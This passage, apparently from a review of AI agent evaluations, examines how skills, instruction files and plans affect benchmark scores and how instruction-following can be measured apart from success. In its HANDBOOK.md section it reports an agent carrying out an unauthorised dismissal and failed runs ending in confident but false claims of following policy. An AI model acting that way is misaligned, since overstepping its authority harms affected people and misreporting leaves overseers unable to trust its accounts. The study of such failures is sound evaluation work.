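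$$S_{\text{text}} - S_{\text{none}} = (S_{\text{filler}} - S_{\text{none}}) + (S_{\text{text}} - S_{\text{filler}}).$$

Suppose the agent solves 40% of cases with no playbook, 37% with filler of the same length as the playbook, and 52% with the playbook. The playbook's content adds 15 points and its length subtracts 3, for a total gain of 12.

A deliberately poor text tests whether the details matter. If a playbook with a missing step does as well as the complete one, either the model ignores that step or the step isn't needed. Comparing texts by several authors shows whether a result depends on one person's wording. In generalizability theory, the text is another facet, which a benchmark holds fixed when it uses one system prompt for every model.

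Few studies make more than two of these comparisons, and they most often leave out the one with filler text. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) guards against relying on one skill author by reporting a conclusion only if it holds on three sets of tasks with different skill authors. The sets also differ in their scaffolds and graders, so if the results differed between sets, it would be hard to tell whether the skill authors were the reason.

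### Expert-written skills

A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts, templates or reference material, which an agent can open when it needs them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks in fields from natural science to finance. Each combination tried every task three times without skills and three times with human-written skills. With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved. Fifteen of them, including the six below, used the OpenHands scaffold.

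| Model in OpenHands | No skills | Expert skills | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.1% | 48.2% | 7.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 29.7% | 53.0% | 23.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 |

The skills changed the ranking a lot. GLM 5.1 was eighth of the 15 models without them and second with them. MiniMax M3 with skills also scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 without them, so a leaderboard that didn't record which models had used skills could easily mislead readers.

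The model accounts for 56% of the variance in the 30 OpenHands scores, the presence of skills for 38%, and their interaction and chance together for the other 6%. Even if every attempt had been equally likely to succeed or fail, chance would explain only about half of the 6%, so some models probably benefit more from skills than others. As with scaffolds, these shares depend on the range of models tested. The 38% comes from comparing expert text with no text, and the difference between two competent authors' texts would probably be much smaller.

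The 16.6-point average gain is probably higher than a typical user would see, because the reviewers who chose the tasks rejected those where skills made no measurable difference. But they also rejected skills that gave away the answer to a particular task, which rules out the most obvious way to inflate the gain. Some of the gain may come from scripts in the skill folders, which save the agent from writing code, and the comparison can't separate their effect from that of the advice.

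The scaffold affects how much a model gains from the same skills. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each gained between 4 and 7 points more in their makers' own scaffolds than in OpenHands. GPT-5.5 started lower in its maker's scaffold, however, so its final scores in the two scaffolds were almost equal. Agents usually opened the skills, so most of the remaining failures came when they tried to apply them.

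Li and colleagues also asked three agent systems to write their own skills and then solve the tasks with only those. All three scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, although expert-written skills had raised their scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Some self-written skills contained mistakes stated with confidence. In other runs, the agent never found the skills it had written, or writing them took effort away from the task. The result is therefore a poor measure of how well models write strategies. In a fairer test, an agent would write the skills beforehand, and the evaluators would then put them where the experts' skills would go.

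The average loss from using self-written skills has also changed between versions of the benchmark. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier version. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), the current 87 tasks include 79 of the 86 in one earlier snapshot, but some of the shared tasks have new instructions, skills or environments, so the larger loss on the current version doesn't necessarily mean that agents have become worse at writing skills.

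### Repository instruction files

Many software projects include a file of instructions for coding agents, often called AGENTS.md. It typically describes the code's layout, build and test commands, and the project's conventions. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) compared agents given no such file, a file the agent had generated itself, or the file the project's developers had written. It tested four models, each in its vendor's scaffold, on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects and 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite. The SWE-bench Lite projects have no developer-written files.

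| Comparison | Average change in tasks solved | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Generated file, SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | 0.87 |
| Generated file, lesser-known projects | −2% | 0.37 |
| Developers' file, lesser-known projects | +2.4% | 0.21 |

None of these changes is statistically significant. The developers' files did better than the generated ones (p = 0.038), but the evidence that it matters who wrote the file is modest, because this was one of four comparisons and each agent tried each task once. Generated files raised the cost of a run by 20% to 23%.

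Gloaguen and colleagues found that the agents followed the instructions in the files well, and so did more exploring and testing. Overviews of the repository didn't help, probably because an agent can find the same information by looking around. The difference from SkillsBench makes sense if a text helps only by giving the model information it doesn't already have. Even in SkillsBench, skills helped less with software engineering (11.6 points) than with natural science (28.8).

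The tests may also have missed some benefits of instruction files. A language model rewrote each issue as a detailed specification, which left fewer gaps for an instruction file to fill. The graders checked only whether the code worked, so agents got no credit for following a project's style or other conventions, even though people often write instruction files for that purpose.

How the file reaches the model could also affect the score. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) treats this as a separate variable. It runs two agents on the same tasks, using three ways of supplying a repository's instructions, with three repeats of each.

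### One plan in eight versions

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of changing the strategy while keeping the model fixed. It covers 21,120 runs of four models in the SWE-agent scaffold, which normally gives the model a four-phase plan for repairing software. The plan is to navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. The scaffold does not enforce this order.

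The researchers first needed a measure of adherence. Their software labels each action with a phase, and it agreed almost perfectly with two human annotators on a sample of 320 actions. Let $\Phi$ be the set of phases in the plan and $L$ the set of phases that appear in the run. The measure has three parts:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\Phi \cap L|}{|\Phi|}, \qquad \text{order} = \frac{\text{LIS}}{|\Phi|}, \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{|\Phi|}{|\Phi \cup L|}.$$

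Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out. Order is based on the longest increasing subsequence (LIS), the largest number of phases that first appeared in the right order. Fidelity falls when the agent adds kinds of action that are not in the plan. The overall compliance score is the geometric mean of the three, $(\text{coverage} \times \text{order} \times \text{fidelity})^{1/3}$.

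In one of the paper's example runs, the agent writes and runs tests in steps 1 to 4, before it has looked at the code. It navigates in steps 5 to 7, edits the code at step 8 and begins validating at step 10. Listed in the plan's order, the phases first appear at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing sequence within that list has three numbers (such as 1, 8, 10), so the order score is 3/4. Coverage is 1, and fidelity is also 1 because the agent takes no actions outside the plan. The compliance score is $0.75^{1/3}$, or about 0.91.

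Another agent navigates, edits the code and submits without running any tests. Its coverage is 2/4, and its order score is also 2/4 because a missing phase can't be in the right place. With a fidelity of 1, its compliance is $0.25^{1/3}$, or 0.63. Both runs failed to fix the bug. Skipping a phase lowers compliance much more than doing it at the wrong time, because a skipped phase lowers two of the three parts. Compliance also doesn't measure quality, so a test that fails to reproduce the bug counts as much as one that succeeds.

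Liu and colleagues then changed the plan and compared the number of tasks solved on 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

| Plan | Tasks solved, compared with the standard plan |
|---|---|
| No plan | Fewer for all four models: slightly for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, substantially for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Reproduction removed | Fewer for all four, most of all for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Validation removed | Far fewer for GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer for DeepSeek-V3; DeepSeek-R1 solved the fewest of the four |
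| Existing tests added at the start and end | Slightly fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, fewer still for DeepSeek-V3, very few for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Summary of changes added | About the same, except for a large drop for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patching moved before reproduction | 196 for DeepSeek-V3, up from 191; moderately fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | More for all four |

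DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on 191 of 497 tasks (38.4%) with the standard plan and 196 (39.4%) with the reordered plan. That difference is well within what chance could produce. When the researchers ran the standard plan three times, DeepSeek-V3's results disagreed on 174 tasks. The results disagreed on 96 tasks for GPT-5 mini, the most consistent model, and 210 for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only the tasks where all three runs had agreed. On those tasks, DeepSeek-V3's success rate was 38.3% with the standard plan and 38% with the reordered one.

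This filter removes much of the luck, but not all. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time will solve it three times in a row about half the time. Even among the filtered tasks, Devstral-small failed 19 with the standard plan but solved them without the validation phase. Agents still validated their patches in such runs, so Liu and colleagues suspect chance was responsible.

#### Why a poor plan can be worse than none

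Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than no plan. Models seem to learn a way of repairing software in training, and they use it when they aren't given another. Without a plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small still went through most of the standard phases. They reproduced the bug less consistently when the plan left out only that phase than when they had no plan. Leaving a phase out seems to have worked partly as an instruction to skip it.

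The evidence from DeepSeek-R1 is much weaker, because its losses reflect its fragile tool use more than the quality of the repair strategy. With the reproduction phase removed, it wrote malformed tool calls on 349 tasks, and the scaffold eventually ended those runs. It did the same on 413 tasks when the plan merely added a summary at the end. That summary has no bearing on the repair, so it is the closest thing in the study to filler text, and it hardly affected the other three models.

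#### Why sensible extra steps can hurt

Running the project's existing tests is good practice, and two of the models already did it unprompted, but DeepSeek-V3 did not. When it ran the tests first, it got long output and often started fixing the test environment instead of the bug. Liu and colleagues conclude that an added step helps only if it fits the way the model already works.

Some models also succeed without steps that seem essential. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5, running in mini-SWE-agent, solved 74.4% of tasks and wrote new tests on about 83%. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of tasks but wrote new tests on only 0.6%. This makes it less surprising that instructions to write tests can fail to help, although the figures don't show how GPT-5.2 would do if it had to write them.

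A strategy can also require a step that the model does badly. Some agents wrote tests that didn't capture the bug, then kept changing their patches to satisfy those tests. Without a plan, the same models skipped the reproduction phase and fixed the bug. The researchers warn that the models may have memorised some of these fixes, since SWE-bench Verified is old and public.

#### What the reminders did

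Repeating the plan every five steps raised success for all four models but clearly raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. Liu and colleagues think the reminders brought agents back to the repair when they had started exploring unrelated folders. That seems plausible, and it would not necessarily raise compliance, which is measured only by whether each phase occurs and when it first appears. Perhaps any regular prompt to stay on task would have helped, which a neutral reminder would have tested. The scaffold repeated the plan more often without changing its wording, so the improvement is strictly an effect of the scaffold.

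The DeepSeek models also show why compliance with a text doesn't measure the text's effect. They followed the standard plan less closely than the other models, yet DeepSeek-R1's performance dropped the most without it. GPT-5 mini was, if anything, more compliant on the tasks it failed, because it tended to skip phases on easy tasks and follow the plan on hard ones. Adherence is even harder to separate from success when policies are long and contain many rules.

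### Strategies by many authors

One plan with a few variations shows little about how much strategy writers differ. The competition in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) shows more, because entrants from many countries wrote prompts for agents that then negotiated with one another. The entrants differed in their experience of negotiation, AI and computer science, and their prompts ranged from warm to domineering.

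The analyses use features of the prompt to predict the result. They cover distributive negotiations, where the parties divide a fixed amount, and integrative ones, where a good agreement can leave both better off. Each is repeated using only the negotiations that ended in a deal. This matters because a forceful prompt might win better terms when there is a deal but cause more talks to collapse.

Such an analysis can find which features correlate with success, but it can't easily show that they cause it. An entrant who writes a warm prompt may also write clearer instructions about price. A stronger test would change only the prompt's tone. In negotiation, unlike in software repair, each result also depends on the opponent's prompt.

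Agents can also write their own strategies from experience. In *Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (2025), an agent tries to fix a bug, summarises the attempt as a short plan and then starts again with that plan. This raised GPT-5's success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 7.2% in relative terms. The gain may come from the plan, but the agent has also already attempted the same task once. Comparing this result with second attempts that use no plan, or a plan from a different task, would help to separate the two effects.

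### Do strategies transfer between models?

People write differently for a better model, so part of what looks like progress in models can be progress in prompts. Jahani and colleagues measured this in *As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts* (2024), using image generators instead of agents. They randomly assigned participants to DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3, and gave them ten attempts to reproduce a target picture. The people with the newer model did better. The researchers then ran prompts written for one model on the other, which let them split the improvement into two parts:

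$$S_{11} - S_{00} = (S_{10} - S_{00}) + (S_{11} - S_{10}).$$

The first subscript is the model and the second is the set of prompts, with 0 for old and 1 for new. The first bracket is the gain from using the new model with the old prompts, and the second is the further gain from using prompts that people wrote for the new model. Each accounted for about half of the improvement. If the new prompts help the new model more than the old one, the split depends on which change is counted first.

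The same replay would work for agents, and SkillsBench comes close to it by giving identical skills to 15 models in OpenHands. Every model's average score rose, so the skills transfer in that sense, but the size of the gain varied widely, from 4.1 to 25.7 points. The results show no obvious sign that the skills favour Anthropic, which introduced the format. Its three models all gained less than the OpenHands average of 15.8 points.

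*StrategyBench* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) more directly separated writing a strategy from using it, although with short questions instead of agent tasks. One Qwen3 model wrote a strategy from a few solved examples, and another used it to answer new questions. The largest model to write strategies, with 14 billion parameters, wrote the most concise and best-formatted ones, but the 8-billion model's strategies often led to more correct answers. Larger models weren't consistently better at using strategies either, and the 4-billion model did best at this in most pairings.

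The value of a strategy also depended on whether the model could reason step by step before answering. When it answered numerical questions directly, using a strategy instead of the examples lowered accuracy from 34% to 16%. With step-by-step reasoning, the strategy raised accuracy from 57% to 70%. Testing the strategies in only one of these settings would have given a misleading idea of their quality.

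If authors tune a strategy on one model, giving every model that strategy in a comparison favours the model they used. Suppose two authors each develop a strategy, one on Model A and the other on Model B, and both models then run with both strategies. The scores are invented.

| | Text tuned on Model A | Text tuned on Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 50% |
| Model B | 48% | 56% |

A leads B by 12 points with the first text and trails by 6 with the second. Averaged over both texts, A leads by 3, and each model does about 9 points better with the text tuned on it. A benchmark that used only one of these texts would show A's lead as either 12 or −6, however many tasks it had.

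The bias can be hard to detect because few benchmarks record which model their authors used while drafting the system prompt. A leads by 4 points here if each model gets its own tuned text, as is the default in Codex. That is a fair comparison of two finished products if both authors had similar skill and time, but it mixes the quality of the models with the quality of the authors. Authors could instead write the text before they see any model's results, as many SkillsBench contributors in effect did by drawing on existing skills. This avoids tuning to the benchmark, though a text by someone who works with one vendor's agent every day may still suit that agent best.

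## How can instruction-following be measured separately from success?

Suppose the refund shop adds a rule that the agent must confirm the price in the order record before it pays. An agent can break this rule and still issue the right refund, or follow it and fail for another reason.

| | Task succeeds | Task fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent follows the policy | Confirms the price and refunds 80 dollars | Confirms the price, then mistypes the order number |
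| Agent breaks the policy | Refunds 80 dollars on the customer's word | Refunds the 120 dollars the customer asked for |

A success rate counts successful runs whether or not the model followed its instructions, so a model that obeys every rule but types carelessly can get the same score as one that ignores the rules and guesses well.

### A benchmark of company handbooks

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents follow long company policies. Each of its 65 tasks puts an agent in a fictional company with its own files and, in nearly every case, email and chat. The request is short, such as dealing with the day's unread email according to the handbook. The handbook is a file of 20 to 124 pages, and the agent has to find, read and apply it over about 30 tool calls.

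Programs then inspect the files and records that the agent leaves behind. Of the 824 checks, 592 test for things the agent should have done and 232 for things it should not have done. In one task, the agent has to schedule exit interviews for three people leaving a university. Three checks test whether the interviews are at the right times, and five test whether anything else changed. One of those five requires the calendar, which starts with 283 entries, to end with exactly 286. An agent that did nothing would pass four of the eight checks, so a score for avoiding forbidden actions means little by itself.

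Panavas and colleagues tested thirty configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, and ran each task four times. A run passes only if it passes every check. These are some of the results.

| Configuration | Strict pass rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, maximum reasoning | 36.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 34.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum reasoning | 21.9% |
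| GPT-5.5 | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.8% |

The scores date from July 2026, and the best score a month earlier was 21.9%. Newer models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which Surge AI's *DAYJOB* ranks on legal work, would probably do better.

An agent can follow most of the rules and still get a low strict score. Tasks have about 13 checks on average, and an agent with an independent 92% chance of passing each one would pass all 13 only about a third of the time. When Panavas and colleagues allowed one failed check per run, Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum reasoning rose from 21.9% to about 46%, while GPT-5.5 rose from 21.5% to about 32%. The gap between them grew from 0.4 points to about 14.

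The paper defends strict grading by arguing that the missed check is often an important control, such as an approval. That makes sense for a company deciding whether to trust an agent. But the strict rate is hard to interpret as a measure of instruction-following, because a run can fail either for breaking a rule or for a task error such as putting a meeting in the wrong slot. Separate results for the two types of check would help, but the paper doesn't give them.

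### How the agents failed

Panavas and colleagues also read the logs of failed runs and found four recurring patterns, though they don't count how often each occurred.

An agent can fail by obeying the wrong person. In one task, a vice-president emails an order to dismiss an employee immediately. The handbook requires written authorization for a dismissal from one of two named people, and the vice-president is neither. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in all three runs described by Surge AI, the company behind the benchmark. In one of them, it did so after searching for the authorization and finding none.

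**Checking and then ignoring the result.** A $7,500 expense needed a manager's approval, but the only approval came from the junior analyst who had spent the money. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up who had posted it, confused the analyst with the finance controller and cleared the expense. This counts as a violation, but it looks more like a factual mix-up than disregard for the rule.

Gemini 3.5 Flash sent an insurer a request based on a lab result that was one day too old, without ever opening the lab file. If the result had been a day newer, the same run might have passed, because the evaluation checks only the final records, not the steps the agent took.

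Nearly every failed run, including Gemini's, ended with a confident report that the agent had followed the handbook.

### Reading a policy or remembering it

Every task has its own version of one of ten base handbooks. The versions differ in details that determine the correct action, such as who may authorize a dismissal or whether a lab result is valid for six months or twelve. In τ-bench, by contrast, all the airline tasks share one public policy, so a model could learn it in training and act correctly without reading it. Here, a model that relies on memory fails wherever the task's handbook differs from the version it remembers.

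An agent's habits can still happen to match an altered policy. For example, a cautious model may hold back a doubtful dismissal under almost any handbook. A better test would run the same task under two versions of a rule. If a lab result is eight months old, the agent should stop under a six-month limit and go ahead under a twelve-month one. If it does the same thing both times, the rule isn't determining its behaviour, even though it gets one of the two cases right. HANDBOOK.md has only one version of the handbook for each task, so it can't make this comparison.

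All thirty configurations ran in a single scaffold that uses OpenHands. In Li, Zhou and colleagues' tests, OpenHands suited Claude Opus 5 much better than PI did, so part of Claude Fable 5's 12.7-point lead here could come from its fit with the scaffold. Chance also matters, because a score near 36% on 65 tasks has a standard error of 3 to 6 points, depending on how often repeated runs of a task agree.

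The scaffold also directly affects how well an agent follows rules. An agent might follow more of them if the scaffold showed it the relevant page before each action. Panavas and colleagues sensibly recommend that companies enforce their most important rules in code, but a benchmark would then no longer test whether the model follows those rules.

### Does stating a rule make a model follow it?

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested a one-sentence rule with language models playing Texas Hold'em poker. The rule compares a player's chance of winning a hand with the pot odds, which are the cost of staying in divided by the size of the pot after paying it. If staying in costs 10 chips and the pot would then hold 40, the pot odds are 25%, so a player with less than a 25% chance of winning should fold.

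A program estimated the chance of winning from 500 simulated deals and worked out the recommended action. The table shows how often each model took that action.

| Prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 53.1% | 55.9% | 54.7% |
| Think step by step | 61.0% | 56.9% | 54.4% |
| Play in a tight, aggressive style | 55.5% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
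| The rule itself | 54.6% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

Adding the rule raised the match rate by 1.5 points for Haiku and 5.2 for DeepSeek, but lowered it by 6.6 for Gemini, compared with no guidance. Wang concludes that putting a rule in the prompt does not reliably improve adherence to it.

However, the grader applied a stricter rule than the one in the prompt. The prompt instructed the model to "call or raise" whenever its chance of winning exceeded the pot odds, but the grader required a raise if the margin was more than 5 percentage points. A model that called above that margin followed its instructions but was counted as non-adherent. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models ignore rules.

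A second experiment avoids most of this problem. Haiku had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the pot odds, the rule (now with the 5-point margin) and its decision. Adding an instruction to apply the rule mechanically, without second thoughts about the hand, raised the match rate from 60.6% to 68.8%. The share of decisions that contradicted Haiku's own numbers and rule fell from 13.9% to 6.8%. How firmly a prompt states a rule can evidently affect how often a model follows it.

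Having the model write out its numbers also helps separate instruction-following from skill, because a model can apply the rule perfectly to a bad estimate and still choose the wrong action. In an earlier run with the same format, about 38% of Haiku's classifiable errors came from bad estimates, 33% from misapplying the rule and 29% from close calls. Misapplying the rule accounted for only 8% of DeepSeek's errors. Most of the DeepSeek errors that looked like disobedience came from bad estimates or close calls, and stricter instructions would probably not have fixed them.

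### Instructions about method

Some instructions concern how to do a task, so a correct result may not show whether the agent followed them. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) gave six models such instructions and checked their tool-call logs. The models are fairly old, with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash among the newest.

| Required procedure | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Read each file separately | 0% |
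| Find and mask personal data before analysing it | 4% |
| Read three sources separately, then compare them | 20% |
| Report on each file before opening the next | 63% |
| Record a reason for every decision | 97% |

Shin suggests that models learn to give reasons but not to work in a particular order, because training rewards good-looking text and readers can see only the reasons. This fits the pattern, but no experiment varied the training reward, and the pattern could also arise because some procedures take more work than others.

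The paper's headline result is that all six models had a compliance rate of 0% in 60 default sessions. But the paper describes the default wording only as "check these files", and if the models received no clearer instruction than that, reading the files in one batch did not break any rule. When the wording explicitly forbade batch reading, compliance was 100% for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini, 10% for Llama 3.3 70B and 0% for GPT-4o. These results are better evidence about instruction-following, and they show large differences between models.

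In a separate experiment, Shin also removed the batch-reading tool, which raised average compliance from 0% to about 75%. Measured adherence can therefore depend heavily on which tools the scaffold provides.

### Plans that agents write for themselves

An agent may also depart from its own plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then work through the task in an ordinary agent loop with the plan in view. The agents carried out all the steps in order in only 12% to 45% of runs on three of the four benchmarks, and in 42% to 68% on the fourth, WebArena.

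The researchers also built four scaffolds that impose a type of plan through code. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks.

| Type of plan | Runs that completed the whole plan | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 59% | 56% |
| Revised after each step | 100% | 63% |
| Split into subgoals | 37% | 84% |
| Several plans tried, best result kept | 98.5% | 92% |

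Agents that revised their plans completed every plan but still failed more than a third of the tasks. Agents with subgoals solved far more tasks, even though they completed far fewer of their plans. The completion rates aren't directly comparable, because an agent that can rewrite its remaining steps can more easily finish them, and because the subgoal plans had about 13 steps rather than about four. Still, ranking the agents by adherence would give a very different order from ranking them by success.

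Plan quality doesn't explain the difference either. A language model rated the plans on ALFWorld, and the correlation between its ratings and success was never above 0.19.

### Final records, logs and judges

Programs that check the final records give the same verdict every time, regardless of how confidently an agent reports success. Microsoft's ThinkingBox takes this approach, grading the records and side effects that an agent leaves behind (Kundu, 2026, *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*). Such checks work well for rules about results, such as a limit on refunds. They can't detect a skipped step that happened to do no harm, and they catch only the violations that their writers anticipated. Exact counts, like the 286 calendar entries, catch more because any unexpected addition changes the total.

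Logs record an agent's actions, but someone has to decide which actions count as which step. Matching actions to a freely written plan is much harder than counting separate file reads. Oota and colleagues compared their matching program with two human annotators on 100 runs, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The program scored 0.31 and 0.34 against the two annotators, who scored only 0.35 against each other. The program is about as good as a person at this task, but people often disagree about whether an agent followed its plan, so the percentages for declared plans are rough. Liu and colleagues got almost perfect agreement in *From Plan to Action*, probably because they only had to sort actions into a few well-defined phases of software repair.

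A language model acting as a judge can assess rules that are hard to program, such as a requirement to be courteous. It is much less useful for checking a procedure if it sees only the agent's final text. Shin compared three ways of classifying 29 sessions:

- **Human raters:** the majority vote of nine people who saw only the text identified none of the 15 compliant sessions.
- **Model judges:** six models that saw only the text were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for guessing.
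- **Log scoring:** a program that read the tool calls was right at least 95% of the time on a simpler yes-or-no version of the question.

The comparison favours the logs because Shin used them to define compliance. The human raters also did worse than guessing, which suggests that they shared a tendency to assume that agents had not complied. Shin offers a proof that nobody can detect the gap from text alone, but it shows only that text can't reveal the part of behaviour that text doesn't predict. That is nearly true by definition and doesn't establish how large that part is. A fairer test of model judges would let them read the logs too.

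Even a simple comparison of a model's words and actions can give the wrong result. Wang first used a program to search Haiku's written reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", and by this measure 26.4% of decisions contradicted the stated conclusion. When Haiku had to state its decision on a separate labelled line, the figure fell to 0.7%. The program had often picked up an option that Haiku mentioned and then rejected.

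### Why compliant runs succeed more often

Comparing the success rates of runs that followed an instruction and runs that didn't can give a badly wrong estimate of how much following the instruction helps, because an easy task makes both adherence and success more likely. In the following invented example, the refund shop gives its agent a checklist and runs 100 easy cases and 100 hard ones.

| | Followed the checklist | Did not follow it |
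|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 72 of 80 succeed (90%) | 18 of 20 succeed (90%) |
| Hard cases | 6 of 20 succeed (30%) | 24 of 80 succeed (30%) |
| All cases | 78 of 100 succeed (78%) | 42 of 100 succeed (42%) |

The checklist makes no difference in either kind of case. The runs that followed it succeed 36 percentage points more often overall because four-fifths of them were easy cases.

Oota and colleagues' results show how this could happen. With the ordinary agent loop, agents were less likely to follow longer plans and also less likely to solve longer tasks. The bias can also go the other way. GPT-5 mini tended to skip phases of the repair plan on easy tasks, which would make a useful plan look harmful.

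Comparing runs of the same task removes differences in difficulty, but low adherence and failure can still share a cause within a run. For example, an agent that crashes at the third step can't complete the later steps of its plan or solve the task, so the crash causes both.

### Giving an instruction and following it

A more reliable approach is to assign the instruction to runs at random, then compare all the runs that got it with all those that didn't. In the example above, both groups would succeed 60% of the time, which correctly shows that the checklist has no effect. Medical researchers do the same when they compare everyone who was offered a treatment with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they took it.

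This comparison measures the effect of giving an instruction. The effect of following it can be larger, because some agents ignore the instruction and others would have done the same thing without it. Let $S$ be the success rate and $A$ the share of runs in which the agent does what the instruction asks. Under certain assumptions,

$$\text{effect of following} = \frac{S_{\text{given}} - S_{\text{not given}}}{A_{\text{given}} - A_{\text{not given}}}.$$

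Suppose an instruction to confirm the price raises the share of runs in which the agent does so from 20% to 70%, and raises its success rate from 50% to 60%. The instruction changed the agent's behaviour in only half of the runs, so the whole 10-point gain must come from that half, where confirming the price raised the success rate by 10 / 0.5 = 20 points.

The formula assumes that the instruction never discourages an agent from confirming the price, and that it affects success only by making confirmation more likely. The second assumption often fails with language models. When Liu and colleagues regularly reminded models of the plan, for example, three models succeeded more often without clearly complying more. For those three, the formula would divide a real gain in success by a near-zero change in compliance and give an implausibly large effect.

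If the shop is deciding whether to add a sentence to its policy, it needs to know the effect of giving the instruction. The effect of following the instruction matters more if the shop is considering code that forces the agent to confirm the price. Oota and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek on ALFWorld show how much these effects might differ. The model solved 44% of tasks with no plan and 48% with a plan in its prompt, but 56% when code imposed a fixed plan and 84% when code imposed subgoals. These gains can't be credited to adherence alone, because the scaffolds also changed how the model planned and divided up the work.

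## How can judgment be tested where the instructions are silent?

The refund shop's policy doesn't mention gifts, so evaluators can't measure adherence when a customer wants a refund on headphones that someone else paid for. The agent still has to choose where to send the money. To test that choice, evaluators need a clear idea of when instructions don't cover a case, and some standard for what makes a choice good in such cases.

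### Four kinds of gap

Let $P_T(x)$ be the set of actions that a text $T$ permits in a case $x$. The case is stated if the set contains one action, or several that the writer considers equally good. It is unstated if the set contains actions that differ in a way the writer cares about. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines a prompt as underspecified when it leaves out essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible.

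Texts can also fail to guide an agent in other ways.

| Kind of gap | Example in the refund shop | What the text permits |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | The headphones were a gift, and someone else's card paid for them | Several actions |
| Ambiguous rule | The policy allows refunds "within 30 days"; the customer ordered 33 days ago but got the parcel 28 days ago | A refund on one reading, a refusal on the other |
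| Conflicting rules | The policy promises refunds for faulty goods and rules out refunds for clearance goods; a clearance item is faulty | Nothing that satisfies both rules |
| Rule that defeats its purpose | Customers must post faulty goods back first; the item is a swollen battery that could catch fire in the post | One action, and a bad one |

The battery differs from the other three examples because the instructions do settle the case. An agent that insists on getting the battery by post scores perfectly on adherence, while one that makes a sensible exception loses marks. In a milder example from *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a user asks an agent to turn on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment, which may call for an exception for emergency contacts. Most of the studies below cover the other three kinds of gap.

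### The same task under different texts

The same task can test judgment or instruction-following, depending on whether the instructions cover the case. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro in 550 simulated everyday scenes. Each scene had an ordinary goal, such as crossing a road, that the models could reach in an acceptable way (using the crosswalk) or an unacceptable one. The study changed only the guidance and kept the scene and goal the same.

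| Guidance | Followed the norm | Followed it and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| Broad reminder, such as "traffic rules" | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| The rule itself | 63.8% | 50.6% |

The models followed the norm in fewer than two-thirds of scenes even when it was written out for them. Some of the failures without guidance must therefore come from trouble carrying out the norm, so the 24.7% understates how often they would have chosen well.

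Zhao and colleagues also gave Gemini a description of the relevant objects and their positions, without the rule. Its compliance rose from 21.6% to 67.1%, close to the 70.4% it reached with the rule. Giving it five general norms retrieved from a database instead raised compliance only to 24.5%. Gemini seems to have learned the norms but failed to detect when they applied. However, describing only the relevant objects is also a hint, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

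Removing a rule without adding anything in its place is difficult. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has seven versions of each of its 48 tasks. One is complete, and the other six make the goal, the context or the restrictions ambiguous or leave them out. Five models in four scaffolds ran every version three times. These are the results for the restrictions.

| Restrictions in the text | Completed the task | Kept to the restrictions | Did both |
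|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

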